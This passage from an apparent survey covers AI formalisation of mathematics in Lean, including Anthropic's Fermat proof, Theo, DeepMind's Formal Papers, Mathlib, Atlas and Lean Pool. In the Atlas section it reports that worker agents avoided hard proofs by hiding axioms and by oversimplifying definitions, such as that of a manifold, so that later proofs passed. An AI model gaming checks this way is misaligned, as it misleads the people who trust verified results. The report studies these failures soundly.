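The agents also struggled to write interfaces, which are small sets of basic theorems that let people use an object without going back to its definition. When the reviewer asked for a cohomology interface, the agents produced a file of almost 800 lines and added another specialised lemma whenever a later proof needed one. They did better with the dimension of a space, which is a simpler notion.

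Ilin and Nugent think this happened because the agents were trying to get the next proof to compile. Lean cannot check whether a definition is good, because that depends on proofs that nobody has written yet. They add that even code with too many narrow lemmas might be useful in a large searchable collection for AI agents.

This is one review of one project, and its model was older than the one that Anthropic used. But Anthropic's own account points to similar problems in the Fermat code. About two weeks after the run, the company asked Claude to compare the proof with Buzzard's project:

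- About two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word. More than 300 files declare the same basic lemma again.
- An upgrade of Lean and Mathlib forced changes in 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair.
- A complete build takes almost six hours on a 96-core machine.
- The versions of Ribet's, Mazur's and Wiles's theorems cover only the cases that this proof needs. The project's documentation warns that nobody should cite them as the general theorems.

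The last point matters most for research that depends on earlier results. OpenAI's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem also uses theorems about modularity, but a person formalising it could not just import Anthropic's versions. They would have to check whether these cover the right curves, and extend the proofs if not. Much of the supporting code about modular curves and related objects may still help. Claude's assessment suggests that people could use it as a reference while writing more general versions for Mathlib, which would not accept the present code.

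Buzzard told Anthropic that the proof's many layers show that AI-written formalisations are now robust enough to build on. This is true within the project, where agents built thousands of theorems on one another. But those agents could post exactly the version of a theorem they needed, while a later user has to work with the existing versions.

### A proof that experts already understood

The Fermat proof is the strongest success so far on ByteDance's third task. The agents formalised the 1995 papers and what they needed from the earlier papers these depend on. They also created many of the missing definitions that Buzzard had considered the main obstacle.

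Formalising the proof was a much easier test of the ability to find papers and build new arguments on them. Mathematicians had identified the relevant literature decades earlier, and Darmon, Diamond and Taylor had set out the argument in a clear order. The agents found some shortcuts, but they knew that a correct proof existed and roughly how it went. Buzzard, who was already 99.9% sure the proof was right, says the formalisation adds nothing to the mathematics.

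Later results suggest that a proof does not need such a settled reputation to be formalised. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by 10 November there was a formal proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number greater than 5 is a sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott had announced a proof in 2013, but the first version had problems, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. When Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. In these cases too, people had already worked out how the proof would go and knew which papers it used.

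On 9 November, Anthropic researchers said that they could now formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours instead of 11 days, although the 11-day version had by then been public for two months.

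## Formal Papers: formalising papers with cited results assumed

Anthropic's agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean because they proved every result that Fermat's Last Theorem depends on. A mathematician who cites Ribet's theorem does not prove it again, and a formaliser can also skip the proof by declaring the theorem as an axiom. Lean then checks only what the new paper adds.

For the invented theorem about the family F of networks, the file would declare the planarity theorem, the triangle theorem and Grötzsch's theorem as axioms. The colouring argument that uses them takes a few lines.

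Someone still has to write the three axioms in Lean, and the confusion about "triangle-free" can recur then. If the axiom rules out triangles altogether but the paper proved only a weaker version, the file still compiles, because an axiom needs no proof.

### Seven papers with their citations as axioms

In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) describe Theo, a system that formalises papers with cited results assumed. They compare this to peer review, in which referees examine a paper's own proofs but generally don't recheck the proof of every theorem it cites. A formal version should likewise prove what the paper proves, and declare what it takes from elsewhere as axioms, each with its citation.

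Theo ran mostly on Claude Opus 4.8 for these papers. It works roughly as follows:

1. An agent extracts the paper's main theorem, with the definitions and assumptions needed to understand it.
2. For each definition that Mathlib lacks, several agents write candidate versions and try to prove well-known facts about them. A wrong definition usually makes some of these facts unprovable.
3. Two checks compare the Lean statement directly with the original. Two more translate the Lean code back into prose and compare that. The system first deletes the comments in the code, because they could mislead the judge.
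4. Agents split the proof into lemmas and, as in Seed-Prover 1.5, check that the lemmas imply the result before proving them.
5. If a lemma is a cited result, the system may declare it as an axiom. The judge from step 3 then compares the axiom with the cited result.

Step 2 would catch the faulty definition of "triangle-free". For example, it could test the obvious fact that adding points and lines to a network that contains a triangle never makes it triangle-free. Under the faulty definition, adding four points was enough to make such a network count as triangle-free.

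Five of the seven papers come from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and the other two are OpenAI manuscripts from 2026. Human experts checked the formal statements against the papers. The costs below are based on list prices for the tokens and total $13,681. The team paid about $1,200 because it used flat-rate subscriptions.

| Subject of the paper | Added axioms | Cost at list prices |
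|---|---|---|
| Communication complexity | 0 | $1,697 |
| Choosing a location by medians | 0 | $1,240 |
| Covers of families of sets | 1 | $688 |
| Reconstructing a string from damaged copies | 2 | $2,609 |
| Mixtures of two bell curves | 3 | $4,527 |
| Points at unit distance | 2 | $2,481 |
| Cycle double covers | 3 | $438 |

#### The two papers without added axioms

Communication complexity measures how many bits two people must exchange to compute something when each knows only part of the input. The first paper refutes the strongest form of the direct-sum conjecture, under which solving several copies of a problem together would take as much communication as solving each separately. Its proof cites two earlier theorems, and Theo proved both from scratch.

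The second paper studies a rule that places a facility, such as a library, at the median of people's preferred positions in each coordinate. For ordinary straight-line distance, the resulting cost is at most about 1.55 times the lowest possible. The paper gives only numerical evidence for a further claim, that the bound increases steadily as the way of measuring distance changes. Theo left that claim out of the formal statements and did not declare it as an axiom.

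#### What the number of axioms measures

The number of axioms depends on how much the system proves as well as on how self-contained the paper is, so it is only partly what Soltani Moakhar and colleagues call "an honest readout of each paper's self-containedness". For example, Theo proved the earlier theorems used in the communication paper but assumed an easier one for the paper on cycle double covers.

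A cycle double cover of a network is a collection of cycles that uses every line exactly twice. For example, the four faces of a triangular pyramid form a cycle double cover of its edges. The OpenAI manuscript proves that a finite network always has such a cover if removing any one line leaves all connected points connected. One of the three axioms in the formal version is Veblen's theorem, that the lines of a network split into cycles if an even number of them meet at every point. Theo could probably have proved this too, since the proof is short. You walk along unused lines until you return to a point you have already visited, remove the cycle this creates, and repeat. You never get stuck because an even number of lines meet at every point.

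Unlike the others, the single axiom in the paper on covers is the paper's own lemma. When agents formalised the argument for it, they found that an earlier lemma was false as stated, and Lean checked a counterexample. Experts confirmed the gap. The theorem may still be true, but the published proof does not establish it, so Theo assumed the disputed bound and proved everything else from it. A reader who sees only "1 axiom" cannot tell whether it is a classical theorem or an unproved step in the paper.

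The formal versions also cover less than the papers. The paper on mixtures of bell curves is best known for an algorithm that learns a mixture from data, but Theo formalised only the theorem that six averages (of x, x², and so on up to x⁶) determine the mixture.

### Almost 28,000 papers

In December 2026, Google DeepMind applied the same method on a much larger scale in its Formal Papers project. It created the first public repositories on 2 December and added a shared library two days later. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) cites an outside survey that counted 27,939 formalised papers in 42 repositories, each covering one period of publication. miho's report on the Czech site Root.cz, *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, gives 25,031, perhaps because the collection was still growing.

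The 42 periods begin before 1500, but most of the collection is recent research. Noles (2026) reports in *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code* that 94% of the papers date from 2020 or later, and that 19 of the repositories contain only a description and a licence. In *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports that 14,937 papers, more than half the total, date from 2024 to 2026. Gemini 4 wrote nearly all of the collection, which has almost 240,000 Lean files.

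#### PaperLib and megatheorems

Papers in the collection can share definitions and theorems through PaperLib, a library that serves the same purpose as Foundation did for Paper2Lean's twenty papers. Writing such a library for every field at once would be an enormous job, so the project also uses "megatheorems", known results from the literature that have no formal proof in the library and that the project declares as axioms. Each paper's metadata lists the megatheorems it uses, and the project's website has a separate ledger of them.

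Lean has not necessarily checked everything a theorem in the collection needs, even though no file contains `sorry`. It accepts a megatheorem without proof, just as it accepts a lemma with `sorry` in place of its proof. The advantage of a megatheorem is that it has a name and a fixed statement that somebody can compare with a published one.

#### Who checked the statements

AI agents did most of the checking. 新智元 found two labels in the papers' metadata, "agent-reviewed" and "not-contacted", the second meaning that nobody had contacted the original authors. Google DeepMind's project website, *Formal Papers*, describes the collection as experimental and warns that humans still need to check whether the formal statements match the published ones, whether the megatheorems are worded correctly, and whether the remarks about individual papers are right.

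The Paper2Lean audit gives a rough idea of what such a verification might find. Human experts found at least one unfaithful item in 7 of its 20 papers, after an AI agent had approved the statements. At the same rate, almost 9,800 papers in Formal Papers would contain one. The real number could be quite different, because Formal Papers covers many more fields and used a different model.

### An axiom with a missing hypothesis

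Lean checks that a theorem follows from its axioms, so the theorem is true if the axioms are. If an axiom is false, the formal proof may be no evidence that the theorem is true.

A standard theorem of calculus is that every bounded sequence of real numbers that never decreases converges, meaning that its terms settle towards some number L. Suppose an agent needs this theorem, declares it as an axiom and forgets "that never decreases":

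```lean
import Mathlib

axiom bounded_converges (u : ℕ → ℝ) (h : ∃ C : ℝ, ∀ n, |u n| ≤ C) :
    ∃ L : ℝ, ∀ ε > (0 : ℝ), ∃ N : ℕ, ∀ n ≥ N, |u n - L| < ε

theorem impossible : False := by
  obtain ⟨L, hL⟩ := bounded_converges (fun n => (-1) ^ n) ⟨1, fun n => by simp⟩
  obtain ⟨N, hN⟩ := hL 1 one_pos
  have a : |(-1 : ℝ) ^ (2 * N) - L| < 1 := hN (2 * N) (by omega)
  have b : |(-1 : ℝ) ^ (2 * N + 1) - L| < 1 := hN (2 * N + 1) (by omega)
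  rw [(even_two_mul N).neg_one_pow, abs_lt] at a
  rw [(odd_two_mul_add_one N).neg_one_pow, abs_lt] at b
  linarith [a.2, b.1]

theorem one_eq_two : 1 = 2 := impossible.elim
```

The proof of `impossible` applies the axiom to the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, which is bounded but doesn't converge. If it converged to some L, then from some point on every term would be less than 1 away from L. Those terms include both 1 and −1, so L would have to be both greater than 0 and less than 0, which is a contradiction.

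Any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a statement P is both true and false, and let Q be any other statement. Since P is true, "P or Q" is true. But P is also false, so Q must be true. The last line of the file uses this rule to prove that 1 equals 2, and the same rule would prove the Riemann hypothesis and also its negation.

#### Listing the axioms

The command that reveals the problem is the same as for `sorry`:

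```lean
#print axioms one_eq_two
```

Its output lists `bounded_converges` alongside the three standard axioms, although `one_eq_two` uses it only through `impossible`. The output contains only the axioms' names, so a reader must look up `bounded_converges` and notice the missing hypothesis.

Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* separates these two steps with seven tiny files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. In Sonny's tests, `#print axioms` exposed the two tricks that relied on an added axiom or a placeholder. Three others changed a definition or a type and passed every automatic check, including one by a separately written kernel, so only someone who read the definitions could catch them. If a megatheorem is misstated, `#print axioms` will list it as an axiom, but someone has to read the statement to find the error.

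A theorem can still be true if its proof assumes a false axiom. If a paper uses `bounded_converges` only for sequences that never decrease, its result is fine. A checker can test this by adding the missing hypothesis, that the sequence never decreases, to the axiom. Lean will then reject every use that lacks a proof of this hypothesis. If the author can supply all the missing proofs, the paper's proof stands.

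### Errors in published papers

When an agent cannot prove a statement, it may look for a counterexample. In Formal Papers, 1,109 papers (4.0%) have a section headed "Refuted Key Results". Noles puts the rate at 2.1% for mathematics and 5.9% for computer science. The difference may mean that computer science papers contain more mistakes or leave more conditions unstated. According to miho, a further 75% of papers carry milder remarks, for instance about differences in wording.

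The 4% is not a rate of confirmed errors. A counterexample that Lean accepts shows that the formal statement is false, but the published statement may differ from it. According to miho, a false alarm can also happen because the agent overlooked a condition or worked from an old version of the paper. Some of the papers were unrefereed preprints. The project cautions readers not to treat a discrepancy as an error in the original paper.

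A counterexample is often much easier for a person to check than a proof. One of the flagged papers, on Bayesian learning, assumes in several derivations that a loss function (a measure of how badly a model fits) has a smallest value. Some functions have none, such as e^(−x), which gets as close to 0 as you like as x grows but never reaches it. Gemini 4 gave a curve of this kind as a counterexample, added the missing condition and proved the corrected theorems. 新智元 reports that the project's notes describe this as a repairable gap. The agent reported four discrepancies in a 2026 paper on quantum computing and corrected them without changing the algorithm or its running time.

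Two cases that miho describes look more serious:

- A paper in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* (2025) concerns ergodic theorems, which are about long-run averages. In one example, certain averages should approach 1 according to the paper, but their real part stays at 1/2. The published version contains the disputed claim. The agent repaired it with a different method of approximation, but it also reported several other problems for which it found no repair.
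- A paper from the 2026 ICALP conference on theoretical computer science adds a rule to a system of proof rules and claims that this makes the system more powerful. The agent objects that the new rule already follows from the old ones. It is as if someone who could already add 1 to a number were also allowed to add 2, which reaches nothing new. The report disputes three claims and offers no repair.

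Whether these objections are right is for specialists to decide.

Formalising a 2018 paper in the collection identified a faulty step in the proof of a lemma and an easy way to fix it. The paper's author confirmed this and found both the mistake and the correct argument obvious in hindsight. The referees had missed the mistake, probably because the lemma was true and they read the passage a little too quickly. The author was mildly embarrassed and called such projects undeniably useful, but noted that some of the Lean code was sloppy. This is one person's account, but referees are badly placed to catch this kind of error, since a true statement gives them no reason to suspect its proof.

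#### Papers without a flag

A paper without a flag may still contain a faulty proof, because an agent that meets a bad step can often find another way to the same conclusion, and Lean then checks the agent's argument rather than the paper's. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, therefore distinguish two tasks. The easier one is to produce any Lean proof of a correctly translated theorem, which does not show that the written proof is correct. The harder one is to translate a whole text so that every definition, statement and proof keeps its meaning.

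They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program ever stops. No program can solve the halting problem in every case, so no method can resolve the ambiguities correctly in every possible text. This implies little about how often a good system will misread an ordinary paper. Similarly, programmers can usually tell whether their own programs stop.

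Their main example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, where they argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Such a mismatch does not undermine the theorem, because Lean checked a proof of an independently written statement, but it matters to anyone who wants to learn the argument from the paper or reuse one of its steps. The same distinction applies to Formal Papers. Someone citing a theorem needs a faithful statement, true axioms and any valid proof, while a referee needs to know whether the author's own proof works.

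### Weighing the method

The strongest point in favour of Formal Papers is its scale. Paper2Lean covered 20 papers and Garg's project 24, while Formal Papers has more than a thousand times as many. Assuming the cited results can also keep the formalisation of a single paper short. The paper on unit distances disproves a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Theo's formalisation of it has 14,831 lines and assumes two theorems from number theory. Another system, Aleph Prover, formalised the paper separately and assumed the same two theorems.

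The method also states a paper's dependencies exactly. A citation may refer to a whole paper without identifying the theorem used, but an axiom must include every hypothesis and the conclusion. For OpenAI's solution to Hilbert's tenth problem, a formaliser could declare the main theorems of its two companion manuscripts as axioms. Lean would then check the rest of the argument, including whether its elliptic curves meet the conditions of those theorems. The remaining doubt would be about the two assumed theorems, which number theorists can read and discuss.

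But assuming cited results in Lean would not have caught OpenAI's sign error. If a formaliser had declared the faulty construction as an axiom, formalisations of the two manuscripts that relied on it could still have compiled. The approach is safest for old theorems that many people have used and riskiest for recent papers, where ByteDance saw the main obstacle.

#### One axiom in many papers

When papers share an axiom, a mistake in it does more damage but is easier to find. Suppose 500 papers need the same cited theorem, and an agent states it wrongly 2% of the time. Stating it separately for each paper would produce 10 wrong statements on average, while a single shared statement would have a 2% chance of being wrong for all 500 papers.

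- If each paper has its own version, about 500 × 0.02 = 10 papers will have a wrong axiom. Finding them means reading 500 statements.
- If all 500 papers share one version, there is a 98% chance that none is affected and a 2% chance that all are. The expected number is still 10, but one careful reading settles the matter for every paper.

Shared megatheorems are worthwhile if somebody reads them, starting with the most widely used. If nobody does, a single omission like the one in `bounded_converges` could undermine hundreds of results. It could also undermine refutations, because an agent can use a contradiction to disprove a correct theorem as easily as to prove a false one. Anyone who checks a reported counterexample should therefore also run `#print axioms` on it.

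AI provers make this risk greater because they search extensively for any route to the goal. AlphaProof Nexus found proofs that relied on an unintended reading of "density" in two Erdős problems, and a prover might use a faulty axiom in the same way without detecting the fault. Provers can also help check axioms by trying to derive a contradiction from each megatheorem before anyone builds on it. A failed search would not prove the axiom correct, however, because refuting a false axiom can take a new idea.

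新智元 describes HumanLean, a system from Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich that helps people trace a proof's cited theorems and assumptions and find places where the Lean code differs from the written text.

#### Replacing axioms with proofs

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues propose "paper chaining", in which an axiom stands in for a cited result only until someone formalises the cited paper. The proved theorem then replaces the axiom in every paper that uses it. People would have to check only the points where one paper connects to another, and Lean would check the rest.

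Replacing an assumed result with a proved one requires the two statements to be compatible. For example, Anthropic's narrow version of Ribet's theorem could not replace an axiom that states the theorem in general. A paper that used only the cases it covers could switch to the proved version once someone had reconciled the two sets of definitions.

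## Mathlib and Atlas: building a shared library of background results

A shared library settles definitions in advance, so anyone formalising a new result can import the background that a published paper assumes. PaperLib and its megatheorems do this for the Formal Papers collection. Mathlib and Atlas have a wider scope. People write and review Mathlib, while AI agents at Meta wrote Atlas from 26 textbooks.

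### Mathlib and its reviewers

Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in the library, many of them generated by software. Of the library's 770 contributors, 60 review other people's work, and 28 of those reviewers are maintainers, who decide what goes into the library.

Reviewing takes time because people have to judge whether a definition is general enough, whether it duplicates something in the library, and whether it is easy for others to use. For example, Mathlib has a single definition of a limit that covers sequences, functions near a point and behaviour at infinity, so the rule that the limit of a sum is the sum of the limits needs only one proof.

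*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) says that careful human review makes people trust Mathlib, but also slows its growth and leaves much of mathematics out. In November 2025, Lean users in the Zulip Chat Archive discussed the library passing two million lines. Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, gives about 2.5 million for September 2026. The two totals may count different files, but they suggest growth of roughly 50,000 lines a month.

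### Atlas: 26 textbooks in a week each

Meta released Atlas in May 2026, with over 45,000 definitions and theorems in about 500,000 lines of Lean. Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, describe AutoformBot, the system that produced it. The sources are free texts, all but one of them from MIT courses, and most of the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6. For each book, AutoformBot works as follows:

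1. A planning agent reads the book and draws up a graph of tasks, one for each definition or theorem, with arrows for the book's own dependencies.
2. Worker agents take tasks whose dependencies are ready. Each has its own copy of the code, and several can race on the same task.
3. A reviewing agent compares the result with the book, and must reject any hypothesis that the book does not have.
4. The system compiles accepted changes in batches. If a batch fails, it splits the batch to find the change responsible.
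5. Other agents score the affected theorems again and create repair tasks. When a worker fails, another agent writes a guide for the next attempt.

A book took about a week. People sent at most a few messages of general advice a day, and for some books none.

The feedback in step 5 mattered a lot. On one combinatorics text, with the same token budget, the full system finished 77% of the statements, compared with 57% without the guides and 51% without the repeated scoring.

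Workers also found many ways to avoid hard proofs, such as hiding an axiom deep in the code. The most disruptive trick was to oversimplify the definition of a complicated object, such as a manifold (a curved space of any dimension). Later theorems could then use the simplified object under the original name.

#### The scores

Three language-model judges score each statement from 0 to 5, one for faithfulness, one for the integrity of the proof, and one for the quality of the code. A statement passes only if it scores at least 3 on all three scales, and 2,855 of the 4,007 statements (71.3%) passed. Rammal and colleagues do not report average scores for faithfulness or code quality.

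A faithfulness score of 3 allows only superficial differences from the book. A judge who describes a difference as "significant" in the explanation can give at most a 2. The code-quality scale is more lenient, since a 3 allows some unneeded new versions of objects that Mathlib already defines. Rammal and colleagues say the code is worse overall than what experts write.

A theorem can also pass when its proof uses another theorem from the book whose own proof still contains `sorry`. The gap counts only against that other theorem. This is a sensible way to locate failures, but it means Lean has not necessarily checked every result that the 2,855 theorems depend on.

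The results vary widely between books. The last two columns divide each book's total by the number of statements that passed. The token counts give more weight to the expensive kinds of token.

| Course | Statements that passed | Lines of Lean per pass | Tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real analysis | 175 of 177 | 13 | 3 million |
| Number theory | 460 of 576 | 119 | 34 million |
| Elliptic curves | 212 of 360 | 105 | 52 million |
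| Representations of Lie groups | 74 of 185 | 684 | 613 million |

Mathlib already covers most of a first course in real analysis, so the agents had little to build. For the hardest statements, the background was often missing from both Mathlib and the textbook. Rammal and colleagues expect that people would struggle with these statements too.

#### What the experts found

Mathematicians with Lean experience reviewed the code for the combinatorics text, Richard Stanley's *Topics in Algebraic Combinatorics*, where 37 of 39 statements had passed. They judged most of it solid. The agents had also corrected a false theorem that certain numbers of absolute value 1 must be roots of unity, meaning that some positive power of each equals 1. The number (3 + 4i)/5 is a counterexample, and the Lean version adds a condition that excludes it.

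But the last two theorems depended on two axioms that the agents had added, and the reviewers concluded that the hardest statements were not faithful. The code also worked only with an older version of Lean. At one point the agents gave an object a second, different definition because it made the next proof easier.

This happened within one book, but AutoformBot formalised all 26 books separately, so Atlas is 26 projects that each build on Mathlib and not on one another. Three of the books are courses by the same lecturer on number theory, arithmetic geometry and elliptic curves, and the method does not ensure that their definitions agree. Rammal and colleagues say that people still have to choose the order of the books and reconcile their conventions.

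### Lean Pool

Lean Pool is an archive of finished formalisations that allows projects to differ and concentrates on keeping them usable. Vasily Ilin and Justin Asher started it at a hackathon. According to Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, it held 211 projects and 3.2 million lines in September 2026. People had written 70 of the projects, AI systems 102, and the two together 39. By December, Lean Pool's *lean-pool* page listed 406 projects and 14,859,540 lines, almost six times the size of Mathlib.

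To join Lean Pool, a project must contain a complete proof of a known result, with no `sorry` and no axioms beyond the standard three. Automatic checks and a language model review submissions, whereas Mathlib uses human reviewers. Ilin blames strict human review for Mathlib's linear growth and wants Lean Pool to become a formal counterpart to arXiv, in which one formalisation imports another as one paper cites another.

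The archive's main service is keeping its projects working. New versions of Lean and Mathlib often break old code, and one upgrade stopped 100 of the 143 projects then in the archive from compiling. AI agents repair the broken code. Without such repairs, a formalisation can become unusable within months, as was starting to happen to the Stanley code.

Some projects build on others, though most remain independent. A proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem, which is about sets of numbers with few distinct sums, uses an entropy library that was already in the archive.

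| Collection | Lines of Lean | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | about 0.5 million | 26 separate projects |
| Mathlib | about 2.5 million | one library, with one general definition of each concept as the aim |
| Anthropic's Fermat proof | about 13 million | one proof, with many theorems only in the cases it needs |
| Lean Pool | 14.9 million | 406 mostly independent projects |
| Axiom's Stacks Project | about 16 million | one library that follows one reference work |

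The last row lists a formalisation of the Stacks Project, a text of roughly 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (November 2026) calls it the largest integrated, reusable library of formal mathematics. Every Lean declaration links to the matching passage of the text, which should make the library's theorems easier to find and check. The best evidence that the library is reusable would be other projects that import it.

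### Two definitions of the same object

The number of lines is a poor measure of how much a new proof can use, because theorems about one definition do not automatically apply to another. In the Stanley code, the agents defined a refined version of the binomial coefficients differently from the book, and the code includes a separate theorem, or bridge, that connects the two definitions. The ordinary binomial coefficients show why such a bridge is necessary.

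The binomial coefficient C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Mathlib defines it by Pascal's rule, C(n+1, k+1) = C(n, k) + C(n, k+1), with suitable starting values. Suppose another project uses the factorial formula n!/(k!(n−k)!) instead:

```lean
import Mathlib
open scoped Nat

def chooseF (n k : ℕ) : ℕ := n ! / (k ! * (n - k)!)

theorem bridge (n k : ℕ) (h : k ≤ n) : Nat.choose n k = chooseF n k :=
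  Nat.choose_eq_factorial_div_factorial h

#eval Nat.choose 0 1  -- 0
#eval chooseF 0 1     -- 1
```

`bridge` proves that the two functions agree whenever k is at most n. But C(0, 1) should be 0, since there is no way to choose one thing from nothing, and `chooseF` gives 1. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below 0, so 0 − 1 is 0, and the formula becomes 0!/(1! × 0!) = 1.

This is the only pair of numbers where the two definitions differ, but it breaks Pascal's rule. For n = k = 0, the rule is C(1, 1) = C(0, 0) + C(0, 1). In Mathlib this is 1 = 1 + 0, but with `chooseF` it would be 1 = 1 + 1. A theorem that holds for all n and k in one project is therefore false in the other. Anyone who wants to carry a result across has to use the bridge and prove that k ≤ n each time.

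A bridge between two functions can be short. It takes more work when two projects construct a whole kind of object differently, such as the real numbers or the points of a modular curve, because the bridge must match up the objects and show that the match respects every operation in a theorem's statement. If 26 projects each had their own version of every concept, connecting them all would take at least 25 bridges for each concept, whereas projects that use Mathlib's definitions need none.

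### How much is missing from Mathlib?

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, estimated in a 2026 talk that Mathlib needs fewer than 1,000 more definitions to cover modern research mathematics. That would be less than 1% of the 135,000 definitions it already has. AI systems could probably write that many quickly, though perhaps not well.

Other evidence suggests that the number is too low, unless it counts only the most widely used concepts. The 38 FATE-X problems that go beyond Mathlib's definitions needed about 90 new ones in total, though some may have been the same. All of these problems are in algebra, one of Mathlib's strongest areas. Mathlib also covers some whole fields thinly. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) describes numerical analysis, the study of methods for calculating approximate solutions, as almost entirely absent.

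One missing definition can also depend on many others that are missing, as in the very long Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture. Definitions are only part of the background. Asher compares two formalisations of OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. One assumed two results from class field theory, a branch of number theory that Mathlib lacked, and took about 33,000 lines. The other proved everything and took 1.2 million. Most of the extra lines were presumably lemmas and proofs, which a count of missing definitions leaves out.

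*AutoformBench* (Cabannes et al., 2026) tested current models on 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources. Mathematicians wrote the formal statements, and the models received the proofs in prose but had to build any missing definitions and lemmas. Success depended less on the field of mathematics than on how well a model could build this background. This supports the idea that gaps in Mathlib are a main obstacle, but it doesn't show how many gaps there are.

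The Annals Challenge could give a better count. Its participants state theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, in Lean without proving them, so they need exactly the definitions that de Moura counted.

### The dispute over formalising everything

In autumn 2026, several mathematicians and organisations argued about how to fill the gaps. Asher endorsed a proposal by the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which would coordinate universities, AI companies, philanthropists and governments. Lichtman compares it to the Human Genome Project and estimates that formalising all known mathematics would take about 10 billion lines of Lean.

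Asher argues that machines will soon produce more mathematics than people can read, and can safely build only on what they have formalised. Separate projects now rebuild the same background in incompatible forms, so it would be better to do this work once. *The Infinity Project*, a proposal from the American think tank IFP, would give mathematics institutes $112.5 million in grants to formalise all of mathematics within five years.

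AI is attractive here because it is fast. Ten billion lines is about 770 times the size of Anthropic's Fermat proof. Producing that much code in consecutive runs of that size would take 23 years at the original 11 days each, or under three years at the 30 hours that Anthropic later reported. Mathlib would need more than 16,000 years at 50,000 lines a month, although its code is more compact. Computers would also have to check the code, and checking the Fermat proof with comparator alone took about 15 hours and up to 300 gigabytes of memory.

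#### The reply

On 16 October, seven leading members of the Lean community responded to calls for haste with *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They support formalizing all of mathematics and are optimistic about AI. According to Alonso (2026), in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, they expect that most of mathematics could be in Lean within three years. But they say that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage: "A lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all."

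They argue that because nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, a formal version is valuable only if people can use it to generalise results, connect fields and improve definitions. They expect Anthropic's code to have little lasting value, and Anthropic's own review found many theorems too narrow to cite. Their other example is the packing of equal balls in higher dimensions. In February, the company Math, Inc. produced a formal proof while a team of mathematicians was still working on one. The team tried to clean up the company's code, then threw it away and started again, with plenty of help from AI.

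Avigad and colleagues fear that a huge library that nobody uses could waste money, discourage good research, disrupt the customs that research depends on, and make a second attempt hard or impossible. They accept, though, that correctness alone can matter, as it did for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which few people can follow. They also praise some of the AI companies' work, including the disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

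#### Where the two sides differ

Asher also wants a single library that defines each concept once, and agrees that the Fermat code would be hard to build on. The disagreement is mainly about whether a poor first version does lasting harm. In the ball-packing case, the team replaced the bad code, so the damage was not permanent, but they could use little of the company's proof.

A poor version could do more harm by hurting people's careers. A student who spends two years on a careful formalisation may get little credit if a rough one already exists. Because of this risk, the organisers of Tau Ceti, a new library, promise to delete material that gets in the way of a student's project.

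The evidence on definitions supports Avigad and colleagues. The agents in Ilin and Nugent's project wrote hardly any good definitions, and every later theorem in a shared library depends on them. The evidence on effort supports Asher, since 1.2 million lines is a lot of background for one short argument, and another project may have to redo the work if it can't reuse them.

Tau Ceti combines parts of both positions, and Avigad and colleagues want more resources for it. People write and review the plans, called roadmaps, while AI systems write the code and review it against published rules, which include checking for mistranslations and vacuously true statements. The library follows Mathlib's design decisions, and Mathlib's contributors may take and improve anything in it. The organisers don't trust AI-written definitions at first, but expect trust to grow as people prove more theorems about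 them. Proving theorems about a definition is a reasonable way to test it, but it takes time.

### One-off checks

Many mathematicians want to check their own proofs but do not plan to contribute to a library. Liehr and colleagues wrote their guide for these mathematicians, and warn that its advice is not for people who want to write polished Mathlib code. Hariharan (2026), in *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, likewise treats verifying a proof and making it canonical as separate tasks, using the ball-packing project as the example. On this view, rough code is fine if everybody knows it is only a check.

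Such checks can settle doubts. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment. In December 2020, Peter Scholze asked for a formal proof of a theorem because he wanted to be sure the argument was correct. A team led by Johan Commelin finished the formal proof in July 2022.

AI has made this much faster. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) reports taking about 36 hours, with collaborators, to formalise a 145-page paper on how fluids mix. The formalisation has 270,000 lines, or almost 1,900 per page, about seven times Paper2Lean's rate with its prepared library. A result on the Navier–Stokes equations took about 48 hours and 414,000 lines. The counts may be high partly because the agents had to build background results, and partly because they wrote in a wordier style.

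One-off checks still depend on a shared library. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives Mathlib as the main reason for using Lean. The basic prompts in the guide by Liehr and colleagues are for papers under 150 pages that need no background beyond Mathlib. A short paper that cites class field theory does not qualify, however simple its own argument, until someone has put that theory into a form others can import.
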